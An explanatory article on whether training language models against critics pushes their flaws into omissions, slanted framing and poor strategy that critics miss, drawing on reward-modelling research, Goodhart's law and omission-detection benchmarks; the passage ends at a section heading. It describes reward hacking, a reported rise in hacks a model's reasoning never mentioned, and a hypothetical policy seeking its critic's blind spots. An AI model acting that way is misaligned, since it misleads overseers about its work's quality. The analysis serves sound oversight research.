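# Whether training AI models against critics moves their flaws to places critics cannot point to

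## What does it mean to train a model against critics?

Training against critics is a way of improving language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model produces an output, such as an essay or a piece of code, and a critic looks for defects in it. The critic can be a person but is often a second language model. Each defect the critic finds lowers the output's score, and training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Much of the method's appeal is that it can be used for tasks such as giving medical advice or writing a long research report, where a program cannot simply compare the output with a correct answer.

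If the critic catches false statements, a model trained against it should make fewer of them. It is much less clear what happens to the flaws the critic misses.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how probable each next token is. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, since it amounts to a rule for producing outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the update down to one line:

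Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy produces output *a* after prompt *s*. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

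One popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), computes Ψ by comparing answers with each other. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a score, and its Ψ depends on how far that score is above or below the group's average. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the best answer gets +0.3, the worst gets −0.3 and the middle two get 0. The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and new answers, often for thousands of batches.

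GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Suppose the answer that scored 0.9 won because its dates were right, but it was also vague about costs. GRPO reinforces the vagueness as much as the correct dates. Over many samples such accidents tend to cancel out, but if vague answers reliably score well, the policy becomes vaguer.

Most systems that learn from human feedback partly limit how far training changes the policy by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen earlier copy. According to Lambert, many newer recipes for training models to reason leave this penalty out.

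### Where the critic comes in

In the original form of the method, human contractors compared pairs of answers, developers trained a *reward model* to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, and the reward model then scored the policy's outputs. Developers can add a critic to this process at several points.

It can advise the human rater. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI, CriticGPT, to comment on code so that the contractors who judge ChatGPT's programs would miss fewer bugs. The person still decides. (They measured how much the critic helped with finding bugs, and did not go on to train a policy on the improved ratings.)

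A critic can set the reward without a person in between. This is the most direct form of training against a critic, because the same critic judges the policy's outputs repeatedly and every verdict goes straight into Ψ.

A critique can also prompt a revision. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that Lambert describes, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle from a written list and rewrites it. After some rounds of this, developers train the model to imitate the final version. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses revision in reinforcement learning. When every answer in a group is wrong, the policy receives a critique of each one and tries again, and some of the new attempts are added to the original answers for the update. In one version, the same critic also sets the reward by judging answers correct or incorrect.

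A critique carries information that a score lacks. Zhang and colleagues let one trained model retry questions it kept failing. The model fixed about 7 percent of them when told only that its solution was incorrect, and 55 percent when given a step-by-step critique. These were reasoning problems with known answers, though, so it was clear what counted as a better answer.

### Three kinds of critic

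**Free-form critique** is written in ordinary prose. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write down a flaw in an answer to a question. Such a critic can raise any complaint, including that something is missing. In one of their examples, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the setting is a video game. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a score, unlike yes-or-no checklists, which are coarse but easy to add up.

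**Claim-by-claim fact-checking** splits an answer into separate factual claims and tests each one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward of this sort. An automatic checker, VeriScore, counts the claims in an answer (T) and the claims that hold up (F), and the main part of the reward is

F / (T + 1)

where the added 1 prevents division by zero. An answer with nine good claims and one bad one scores 9/11, or about 0.82. Delete the bad claim and it scores 9/10. That is the intended effect. But nothing in the fraction registers a fact that the answer never brought up. The full reward has two further parts: a term that grows with the number of supported claims, log(1 + F), and a bonus when a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The bonus is there as a guard against training that makes answers less helpful.

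**Rubric scoring** uses a checklist. A *rubric* is a set of criteria, usually weighted, and a *verifier*, normally another language model, decides how well an output meets each of them. Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

The verifier gives response y to prompt x a score s on criterion c, which has weight w. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the verifier answers only yes or no, and some criteria have negative weights because they describe things a response should avoid.

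The criteria usually differ from prompt to prompt. Lambert prints a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and includes softer criteria such as engaging language. Writing these lists by hand is expensive, so developers often have a model do it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or science prompt, based on a reference answer, and to label each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

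Unlike the fraction F / (T + 1), a rubric can therefore penalise an answer for leaving something out, but only if the person or model that wrote the rubric thought of the missing item beforehand.

### Why developers wanted critics

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives examples of tasks that are too hard for human evaluators, such as spotting every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. If people miss errors when they rate such outputs, a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the errors people miss. Saunders and colleagues propose critics as a remedy, reasoning that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. In their experiments, people found more flaws with a critic's help.

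Critics are also one piece of a larger plan. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed *recursive reward modelling*, a scheme for training models on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. It runs as follows:

1. People train a first model, A₁, on a task simple enough for them to judge.
2. A₁ helps people judge the outputs of a second model, A₂, which learns a harder task.
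3. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on up.

Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels is slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and a person combines the results into a judgement. The scheme depends on the paper's stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of the scheme and do not know whether critique works for the later steps.

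Leike and colleagues also saw a weak point, which is that somebody has to split the job of judging into parts that cover everything. If no assistant looks at some aspect of the novel, they warn, training might push that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. They suggested having one model propose the split and another criticise it for what it omits. This seems sensible, but the second model then has to notice what is missing, which was the original difficulty.

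### A memo with no false sentence

Each of CriticGPT's comments attaches to a quoted piece of the answer. This makes it a *local critique*, a criticism tied to an identifiable part of the output, such as a false sentence or a buggy line. Some defects do not fit this format. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a complex bug can span many lines of a program, and they did not investigate such cases.

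In an invented example, a manager gives a model a folder of documents and asks whether the company should move all its battery purchases to one supplier. The model writes a memo in favour. The memo correctly states that the supplier's price is 18 percent lower, that it delivered 97 percent of last year's orders on time, and that two competitors already buy from it. The memo omits a letter in the folder showing that the supplier's only factory loses its operating permit in March.

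If the delivery figure had been wrong, a critic could have quoted the sentence and corrected it. The missing permit is an *omission*, something important that the output should contain but doesn't, so there is no sentence to quote. A critic could still object that the memo should mention the permit, but it would first have to read the folder to work out what belonged in the memo. A critic that checks the memo sentence by sentence gives it a perfect score.

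Mentioning the permit might not fix the memo. The model could put it in half a sentence on page three, after two pages about savings. The memo would then leave out nothing and contain nothing false, but a busy manager may well sign anyway. This is a fault of *framing*, the emphasis, order and wording that shape a reader's conclusion without any false statement.

Or the memo might compare five suppliers on price when the company's real danger is relying on any single supplier. Every step is sound, but the memo answers the wrong question. This is a fault of *overall strategy*, the general approach an output takes to its task.

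### The worry

A critic's score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that training raises in place of the quality people want. The manager wants a good decision, and training uses the number of flagged sentences as a stand-in for that.

The standard warning about proxies is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Lambert also gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is too strong for most training runs, in which real quality often rises with the proxy at first and then falls.

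A policy is *reward hacking* when it raises the proxy reward while the intended quality stagnates or falls. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games, in which an agent learned to earn increasing reward from a fixed reward model while its true game score plummeted. The policy doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the update strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

A second memo might warn about the permit but also estimate what a shutdown would cost, a figure that nothing in the folder supports. A fact-checking critic flags the estimate, so the second memo scores lower than the first, even though it is far more useful to the manager. In its strongest form, the worry is that this happens systematically. Training against a critic would then select for omissions, slanted framing and bad strategy, not just leave them untouched, because outputs with those flaws would outscore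 outputs whose flaws are easy to see. The critic would report fewer problems as the work got worse, and on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, nobody would be well placed to notice.

Three things need settling before anyone should accept or dismiss this:

1. **Whether flaws move at all.** If a critic removes the false sentences, omissions will make up a larger share of whatever is wrong with the output, even if there are no more of them than before. Movement means that omissions and the rest become more common or more serious *because* the training penalised something else. It is also possible that criticism improves the whole output, including the parts no critic mentioned.
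2. **By how much.** A model that drops forty false claims and one useful caveat has probably got better. A model that drops one false claim and the warning about the permit has not.
3. **What prevents it.** The critic could have access to the folder as well as the memo, for instance, or a person could judge the finished memo as a whole. Such measures cost time and money, and each of them might leave gaps of its own.

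## Why might criticism move flaws instead of removing them?

Suppose a model's reports contain, on average, 10 flaws that a critic can flag and 10 that it cannot, such as omissions and slant. Training against the critic removes 8 of the flaggable flaws and adds no new ones. The reports are now better, but 10 of the 12 remaining flaws are unflaggable, so the unflaggable share has risen from 50 percent to 83 percent. Someone who reads the new reports will notice that most of their flaws are omissions or slant, and may wrongly conclude that training taught the model to hide its flaws.

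This is the *composition effect*, in which unflagged flaws make up more of what remains only because flagged ones were removed. *Displacement* is the stronger claim that unflagged flaws became more numerous or more serious because the training penalised flagged ones. If the reports had ended up with 2 flaggable flaws and 13 unflaggable ones, three flaws would be new, but the unflaggable share would be 87 percent instead of 83. The share is therefore almost useless as evidence of displacement. Researchers have to count the unflaggable flaws and judge how serious each one is. They also need a similar model trained without the penalty for comparison, because omissions can increase for unrelated reasons.

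Displacement can also happen while the work improves, since fifteen flaws are fewer than twenty and the three new ones may be minor.

In at least one real case, the number of hidden flaws rose, not just their share. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while the share of hacks that its reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, whereas a composition effect would have left their number unchanged.

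Neither effect requires the policy to have a model of the critic. A policy with even a partial model of its critic could also search for flaws the critic misses. This third possibility would be worse, because such a policy might respond to a better critic by finding other flaws that the new critic misses.

### Five claims and what to pay for them

A small example shows how displacement can arise without any such cunning. A model is answering a question and has five claims it could include. They are true with probability 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The reader gains 1 from a true claim and loses 1 from a false one, so a claim that is true with probability *p* is worth

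p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. Anything more likely true than false is worth including. All five claims together are worth 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 3.68.

If training rewards the share of claims that are true, an answer with only the safest claim has an expected score of 0.99. Adding the next claim lowers this to 0.97, and including all five lowers it to 0.87. The policy that maximises this reward therefore makes only the safest claim, and the reader loses almost three quarters of the full answer's value.

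A reward that only subtracts points for errors is even worse. The full answer has 0.66 expected errors and an empty answer has none, so the best policy under this reward is to give an empty answer.

The fraction F / (T + 1) from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does surprisingly well here. An answer with one claim scores 0.99/2, or 0.495. Four claims score 3.64/5, or 0.728, and all five score 4.34/6, or 0.723. The policy therefore drops only the claim least likely to be true. The added 1 in the denominator happens to penalise very short answers, but this benefit fades as answers get longer, since adding 1 to fifty claims changes little.

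| What the reward counts | Claims the policy includes | Expected value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| True claims minus false claims | All five | 3.68 |
| True claims / (all claims + 1) | The four likeliest | 3.28 |
| Share of claims that are true | The likeliest one | 0.98 |
| Errors only, as a penalty | None | 0 |

Developers who notice that their model has become terse might decide to pay for content. Let the reward be *r* for each claim, minus 1 for each false claim that the critic detects, and let the critic detect a false claim with probability *d*. Including a claim then changes the expected reward by r − d(1 − p), so the policy includes it whenever

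r > d(1 − p)

With r = 0.4 and a critic that catches 80 percent of false claims, this rule includes exactly those claims that are more likely true than false, which is what the reader wants. If the critic catches only half of false claims, the threshold falls to p = 0.2. The policy then includes a sixth claim, which has only a 0.3 chance of being true, because 0.4 is more than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The reader loses 0.4 on average from this claim, as much as from leaving out the 0.70 claim. If the critic catches fewer than 40 percent of false claims, the policy gains by including even claims that are certainly false.

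The flaw moves towards whatever the reward doesn't account for. The model leaves out useful truths when the reward gives no credit for content, and adds falsehoods when the reward does give credit for content but the critic is poor at detecting them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies similar arithmetic to the tests that developers use to compare models. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains and "I don't know" scores zero, a model improves its expected score by answering whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. A penalty nine times as large raises that threshold to 90 percent. Scoring seems to affect models in practice too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger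 models.

The example relies heavily on the assumption that the probabilities are fixed. The policy can decide what to include but cannot find out more, whereas a real model might respond to a fact-checker by checking its facts.

### Teachers and builders

Economists debated this problem in people long before anyone raised it about chatbots. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

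In the paper's model, an agent (here the teacher) divides effort between tasks, and a principal (the school) pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on whatever it can measure. Suppose the school can measure basic skills, with some noise, but cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + R·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

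The denominator shrinks the bonus when test scores are noisy (σ₁²) or the teacher dislikes risk (R). In the numerator, B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder it becomes to work on one task when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how much harder it becomes to teach higher-order thinking when the teacher does more of it. An extra unit of work on basic skills therefore reduces work on higher-order thinking by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, and the school loses B₂ for each of those units.

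If B₁ and B₂ are 1 and C₂₂ is 2, the numerator is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 1, half of what it would be if the tasks were unrelated. When C₁₂ is 2, the numerator is zero and the school should pay no bonus. When C₁₂ is −1, teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, so the numerator rises to 1.5 and the school should reward test scores more than it would if it cared only about basic skills. The worry about critics therefore has force only if C₁₂ is positive.

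Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous, careful and helpful. Three assumptions matter:

- An hour on one task costs the builder exactly as much as an hour on the other.
- The house is worth nothing to the owner if the builder puts no effort into the unmeasured task.
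- The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the owner asks.

Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

A language model faces trade-offs similar to those of a worker with limited hours. Its answers have limited length, it has limited computation to produce them, and a training update that strengthens one habit can weaken another. The nearest equivalent to paying a worker a fixed wage would be to leave the critic's score out of the reward and rely on the model's existing habits, but that would also give up the benefits of criticism.

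Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the model over to trained AI. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the model's behavior responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are finite. In their set-up the model acts as if it gave each quality a weight:

- evaluated quality: λ·v + (1 − λ)·w
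- unevaluated quality: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is how much people care about the quality and v is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives behavior, as opposed to goals the model has absorbed from its developers. Unevaluated qualities always get the lowest weight relative to their importance. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities therefore get less effort than they should, as long as every quality gets some. They conclude that reward hacking is structural and not a bug that developers can fix.

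The proof is sound, but a large distortion of effort need not cause a large loss of value. In an example with two equally important qualities, one evaluated and one not, v and w are both 1, λ = 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of one unit of effort is 0.5 on each, but the model spends 0.8 on the evaluated quality and 0.2 on the other. Total value falls by only about 5 percent, because the first bit of effort on each quality improves it the most.

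The theorem also compares the model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. If training tripled the effort available, the neglected quality would get 0.6 units, more than it had under the ideal split of the smaller budget. A model can improve at everything and still fall short of the ideal, so the theorem does not establish displacement.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do look at what happens over time, and reach a much bleaker result. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as high as it can.

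The first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not yet have converged.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. Given some technical conditions, the first requirement holds if people care less about an extra unit of something, relative to the resources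 it takes, the more of it they have.

The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The system's value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because they are the easiest to measure.

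Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the machine keeps shifting resources. If no attribute can fall below zero, the machine stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

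For critics, the mentioned attributes are the defects a critic can flag, and the unmentioned ones are coverage, emphasis and choice of approach. The theorem predicts that a model will sacrifice coverage entirely once it has run out of other ways to raise the critic's score. But the theorem's assumptions are demanding. The machine must optimise the proxy all the way, whereas developers can stop when they like. Resources must also be tight, but a language model early in training is probably nowhere near the point where improving one attribute requires sacrificing another, so it can learn to make fewer false claims and fewer omissions at the same time. The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation ends up, but not how soon the decline begins.

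Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. The first is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Then, with a suitably chosen proxy, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that holding these attributes fixed is difficult when the list is long and partly unknown. The second is for the person to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

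### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms with different implications for flaws. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the critic's scores. Each score is true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest-scoring outputs partly means choosing ones the critic overrated. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, outputs that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better than average. They are still better, so this kind of noise makes progress look larger than it is and leaves unflagged flaws in place, but doesn't add new ones.

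*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if the critic is occasionally wrong by a huge margin, and such errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the very highest scores go with *lower* quality. A perfect score for the battery memo would be an error of this kind, since the memo could ruin the company.

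*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, fewer flagged claims may well be a sign of care, but an answer with no flagged claims may simply make no claims, as happened in the five-claim example.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. In ordinary writing, fewer errors and better coverage go together because careful research produces both. A policy that lowers its error count by deleting sentences has done no research, so its coverage does not improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

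*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In a "cobra effect", the person in charge rewards the agent according to the measure, and the agent finds an unwanted way to raise it. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Displacement by training fits this kind best, since the developers supply the incentive. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent has its own goals and acts in anticipation of how others will use the measure. A policy that deliberately looks for its critic's blind spots to get something else past it is an example of this second kind.

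In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it studied as unlikely to be capable of manipulating their reward model, but called it plausible that later ones would be. Wang and Huang conjecture that a weak model gains most by working on its output, but that this work brings smaller gains as the model gets stronger, until it gains more by making the output harder to evaluate. Past that threshold, they suggest, a more capable model could leave people worse off. They also describe a milder version that needs no intent, in which stronger models write longer and more intricate outputs and a fixed critic can check less and less of them. The milder version seems more plausible as a description of ordinary training, and it already makes the gap between score and quality harder to see.

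### When the argument fails

Criticism probably moves flaws only when there is a trade-off between qualities, one of them is neglected, and the critic cannot detect the neglect.

**Fixing local errors may do no harm elsewhere.** Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses these terms in discussing models of this family. The sign of C₁₂ again shows which case applies. To get the supplier's delivery figures right, a model has to open the folder, where it may well come across the letter about the permit. In this case, a critic that checks only figures would reduce omissions. Wang and Huang accept that unevaluated qualities can benefit in this way, but argue that some shortfall remains unless every one of them is perfectly tied to something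 the evaluation covers.

Whether the tasks are complements depends partly on how the model learns to avoid errors. It can look up a doubtful claim or delete it. Deletion is usually easier because it requires no new knowledge and works on any topic, so training that rewards both equally will probably produce a lot of deletion. If training penalizes a missing claim as much as an error, deletion no longer helps and research is the better option.

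**Local checks may together cover every aspect of quality.** If a program only has to sort lists, and a checker can prove that every output is in order and contains the same items as the input, a flaw cannot move somewhere the checker would miss it. Wang and Huang mention formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, as a case where evaluation could cover everything. Even then, the specification has to be complete. A checker that tested only the order of the list would pass a program that returned an empty list.

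**The reward may contain another term for the neglected quality.** In the five-claim example, adding a reward of 0.4 per claim removed the problem when the critic caught 80 percent of errors. The same reward did harm when the critic caught only half, so its size has to suit the critic.

An overall grade for the finished output could also serve as the extra term, provided the grade falls when the neglected quality falls. A judge who reads the memo without the folder will not notice that the permit is missing, so the omission will not lower the grade. Wang and Huang reject overall grades altogether, arguing that a single score gives the AI model only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge. That seems wrong, because in their own model what people want is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score equal to that sum would direct effort perfectly.

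**The critic may be able to flag omissions.** Suppose a critic detects a false claim with probability *d* and notices the absence of a true one with probability *q*, and that each costs the policy 1 point. Leaving a claim out then has an expected cost of q·p, and including it has an expected cost of d(1 − p). The policy includes the claim when

p > d / (d + q)

If the critic notices omissions as often as errors, the bar is 0.5 and the policy includes all five claims, as the reader would like. But noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there, so *q* is likely to be the smaller of the two rates. If the critic catches 80 percent of false claims and 10 percent of missing true ones, the bar is 0.89. The policy then keeps three claims and drops two, and the reader loses more than a quarter of the answer's value.

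## Which flaws can a critic point to?

The detection rates in the five-claim example, 80 percent for false claims and 10 percent for missing ones, were invented. Since 2022 several groups have measured real rates, usually by planting a flaw in a text and counting how often a critic finds it. Language models are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements, but the size of the difference depends a lot on how the critic searches.

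### Critics that assist people

The oldest of these experiments had fairly encouraging results for omissions. Saunders and colleagues gave contractors a passage of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. The contractors had to list every fault they could find in the summary, and half of them also saw eight model-written critiques.

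Some writers deliberately made their summaries misleading, for example by contradicting a detail deep in the passage or leaving out an important one, and noted the flaw they had planted. Contractors found that flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the critiques (each figure has a margin of about 5 points).

Most of the model's critiques concerned coverage, meaning that the summary left out relevant information from the passage. So a critic can flag omissions, at least when it has the source. While collecting training data, the researchers sometimes asked people to highlight the text behind each critique. People had to highlight part of the summary for an inaccuracy and part of the passage for missing information, so an omission can also have a location, though in the source.

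The 45 percent figure combines omissions and inaccuracies, so it doesn't show which kind the critiques helped with more. The critic wrote critiques whether or not the summary had any flaws, and a person discarded the bad ones. A critic that sets a reward has to discard bad critiques itself, which makes its job harder.

The share of answers in which contractors found no fault rose from under 15 percent for the weakest models to over 30 percent for the best. Much of this rise is presumably real improvement, but some of these answers may have had flaws that the contractors missed. In the assistance experiment, contractors working alone criticised 54 percent of the model's summaries, and contractors given critiques criticised 78 percent. About a quarter of the summaries therefore drew criticism only when the reader had critiques.

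CriticGPT ties each comment to a quoted passage, so it suits bugs that are visible in the code, but it can also catch some omissions. In one published sample, a program encrypts a message but throws away the authentication tag, the piece of data that would reveal tampering. CriticGPT quoted the line that computes the tag and flagged that nothing verifies it. The code contained a line related to the missing check, whereas the battery memo contains nothing that hints at the missing permit.

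McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT found a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a rating that low only 6 percent of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had found a problem. Even so, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that the first contractor had missed.

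Two of the study's less prominent results are more worrying. CriticGPT learned mainly from bugs that contractors had planted, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them, so a critic can acquire blind spots from its training. Critiques also did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard competition problem. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic used too little computation compared with what went into finding the solutions. Training a policy can create the same imbalance, since the policy makes many attempts and the critic checks each one only briefly.

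### Recognising a bad answer without explaining it

A critic might be able to tell that an answer is bad and still be unable to point out what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this with the *generator-discriminator-critique gap*. One model does three jobs: it writes answers, estimates whether an answer contains flaws, and writes critiques. To put the jobs on a common scale, the researchers compared three ways of getting an answer to a question:

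- **Generator:** take a single answer from the model.
- **Discriminator:** take two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one whose critique a person finds less serious.

If the discriminator's choices are better than those based on critiques, the model has information about quality that it isn't putting into its critiques.

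That was the result for summaries, and the discriminator's lead did not shrink as models got larger. The discriminator also led on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The discriminator could lead on summaries without detecting flaws that the critiques leave out. For example, it could recognise a particular contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's answers tend to attract complaints.

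McAleese and colleagues found the opposite cases, where critics caught bugs that a classifier missed. They trained the classifier to tell whether a contractor had planted a bug in code. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time.

Saunders and colleagues admit their approach cannot bring out problems that a model cannot put into words, and say this may be a core difficulty of aligning AI. Long arguments whose error nobody can locate raise a similar problem. A discriminator could in principle give a low score to a slanted memo in which no critic can point to a flaw. But nobody could check whether the slant lowered the score or something irrelevant did, such as the memo's length.

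*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested similar skills on harder material. It used long solutions and arguments in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (a constructed language), with experts' notes on the errors. A critic had to decide whether each one was flawed and, if so, name the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o detected flawed solutions about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did, but was much worse at naming the error.

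Human experts showed a similar drop. A lawyer checking legal arguments sentence by sentence classified 90 percent of the sentences correctly, but gave a matching account of the error for only 59 percent of the flawed ones. Part of the gap is probably due to experts describing the same problem differently, and a language model judged which descriptions matched.

The hardest errors to identify were in arguments that reached the right conclusion. Programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. They identified the flaw 60 percent of the time when the verdict was wrong, but only 26 percent of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning faulty. The models' scores dropped sharply as well. A critic who knows the right answer can tell from a wrong verdict that the argument contains an error, but has no such clue when, for example, a memo recommends a decent supplier for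 bad reasons.

### Why absence is harder than presence

None of these experiments measured omissions separately. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) did so in *AbsenceBench*, with a very simple test. They deleted roughly a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave language models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. A basic file-comparison program can do this without error.

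The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 71 out of 100, which falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

All three models the researchers tested scored close to 99.5 on lines inserted into poems, but between 30 and 74 on lines deleted from them. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out in a poem, while a deleted line leaves nothing that stands out.

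Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens as it writes. Attention works by picking out tokens, and a gap contains none. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when they put a placeholder wherever they had deleted a line. A critic can't use this remedy in practice, because someone would have to find the gap before marking it.

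*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. To notice that a list lacks something, a reviewer has to work out what the list should contain, which is the same job as writing it. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1 when it judged the words one at a time, but only 0.48 when it had to list all the qualifying words at once.

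They also had models review answer keys with a planted error. The reviewers caught wrongly included words six to seven times as often as missing ones, but they also objected to correct keys. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percent for wrong inclusions and 9 percent for omissions, and the second figure is too uncertain to rule out zero.

With time to reason, GPT-5.1 largely overcame this weakness and became almost as good at listing the words as at judging them. But the rule "contains a double letter" fully determines what belongs on that list, and no comparable rule exists for a memo about batteries.

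### Looking for a missing fact in a medical note
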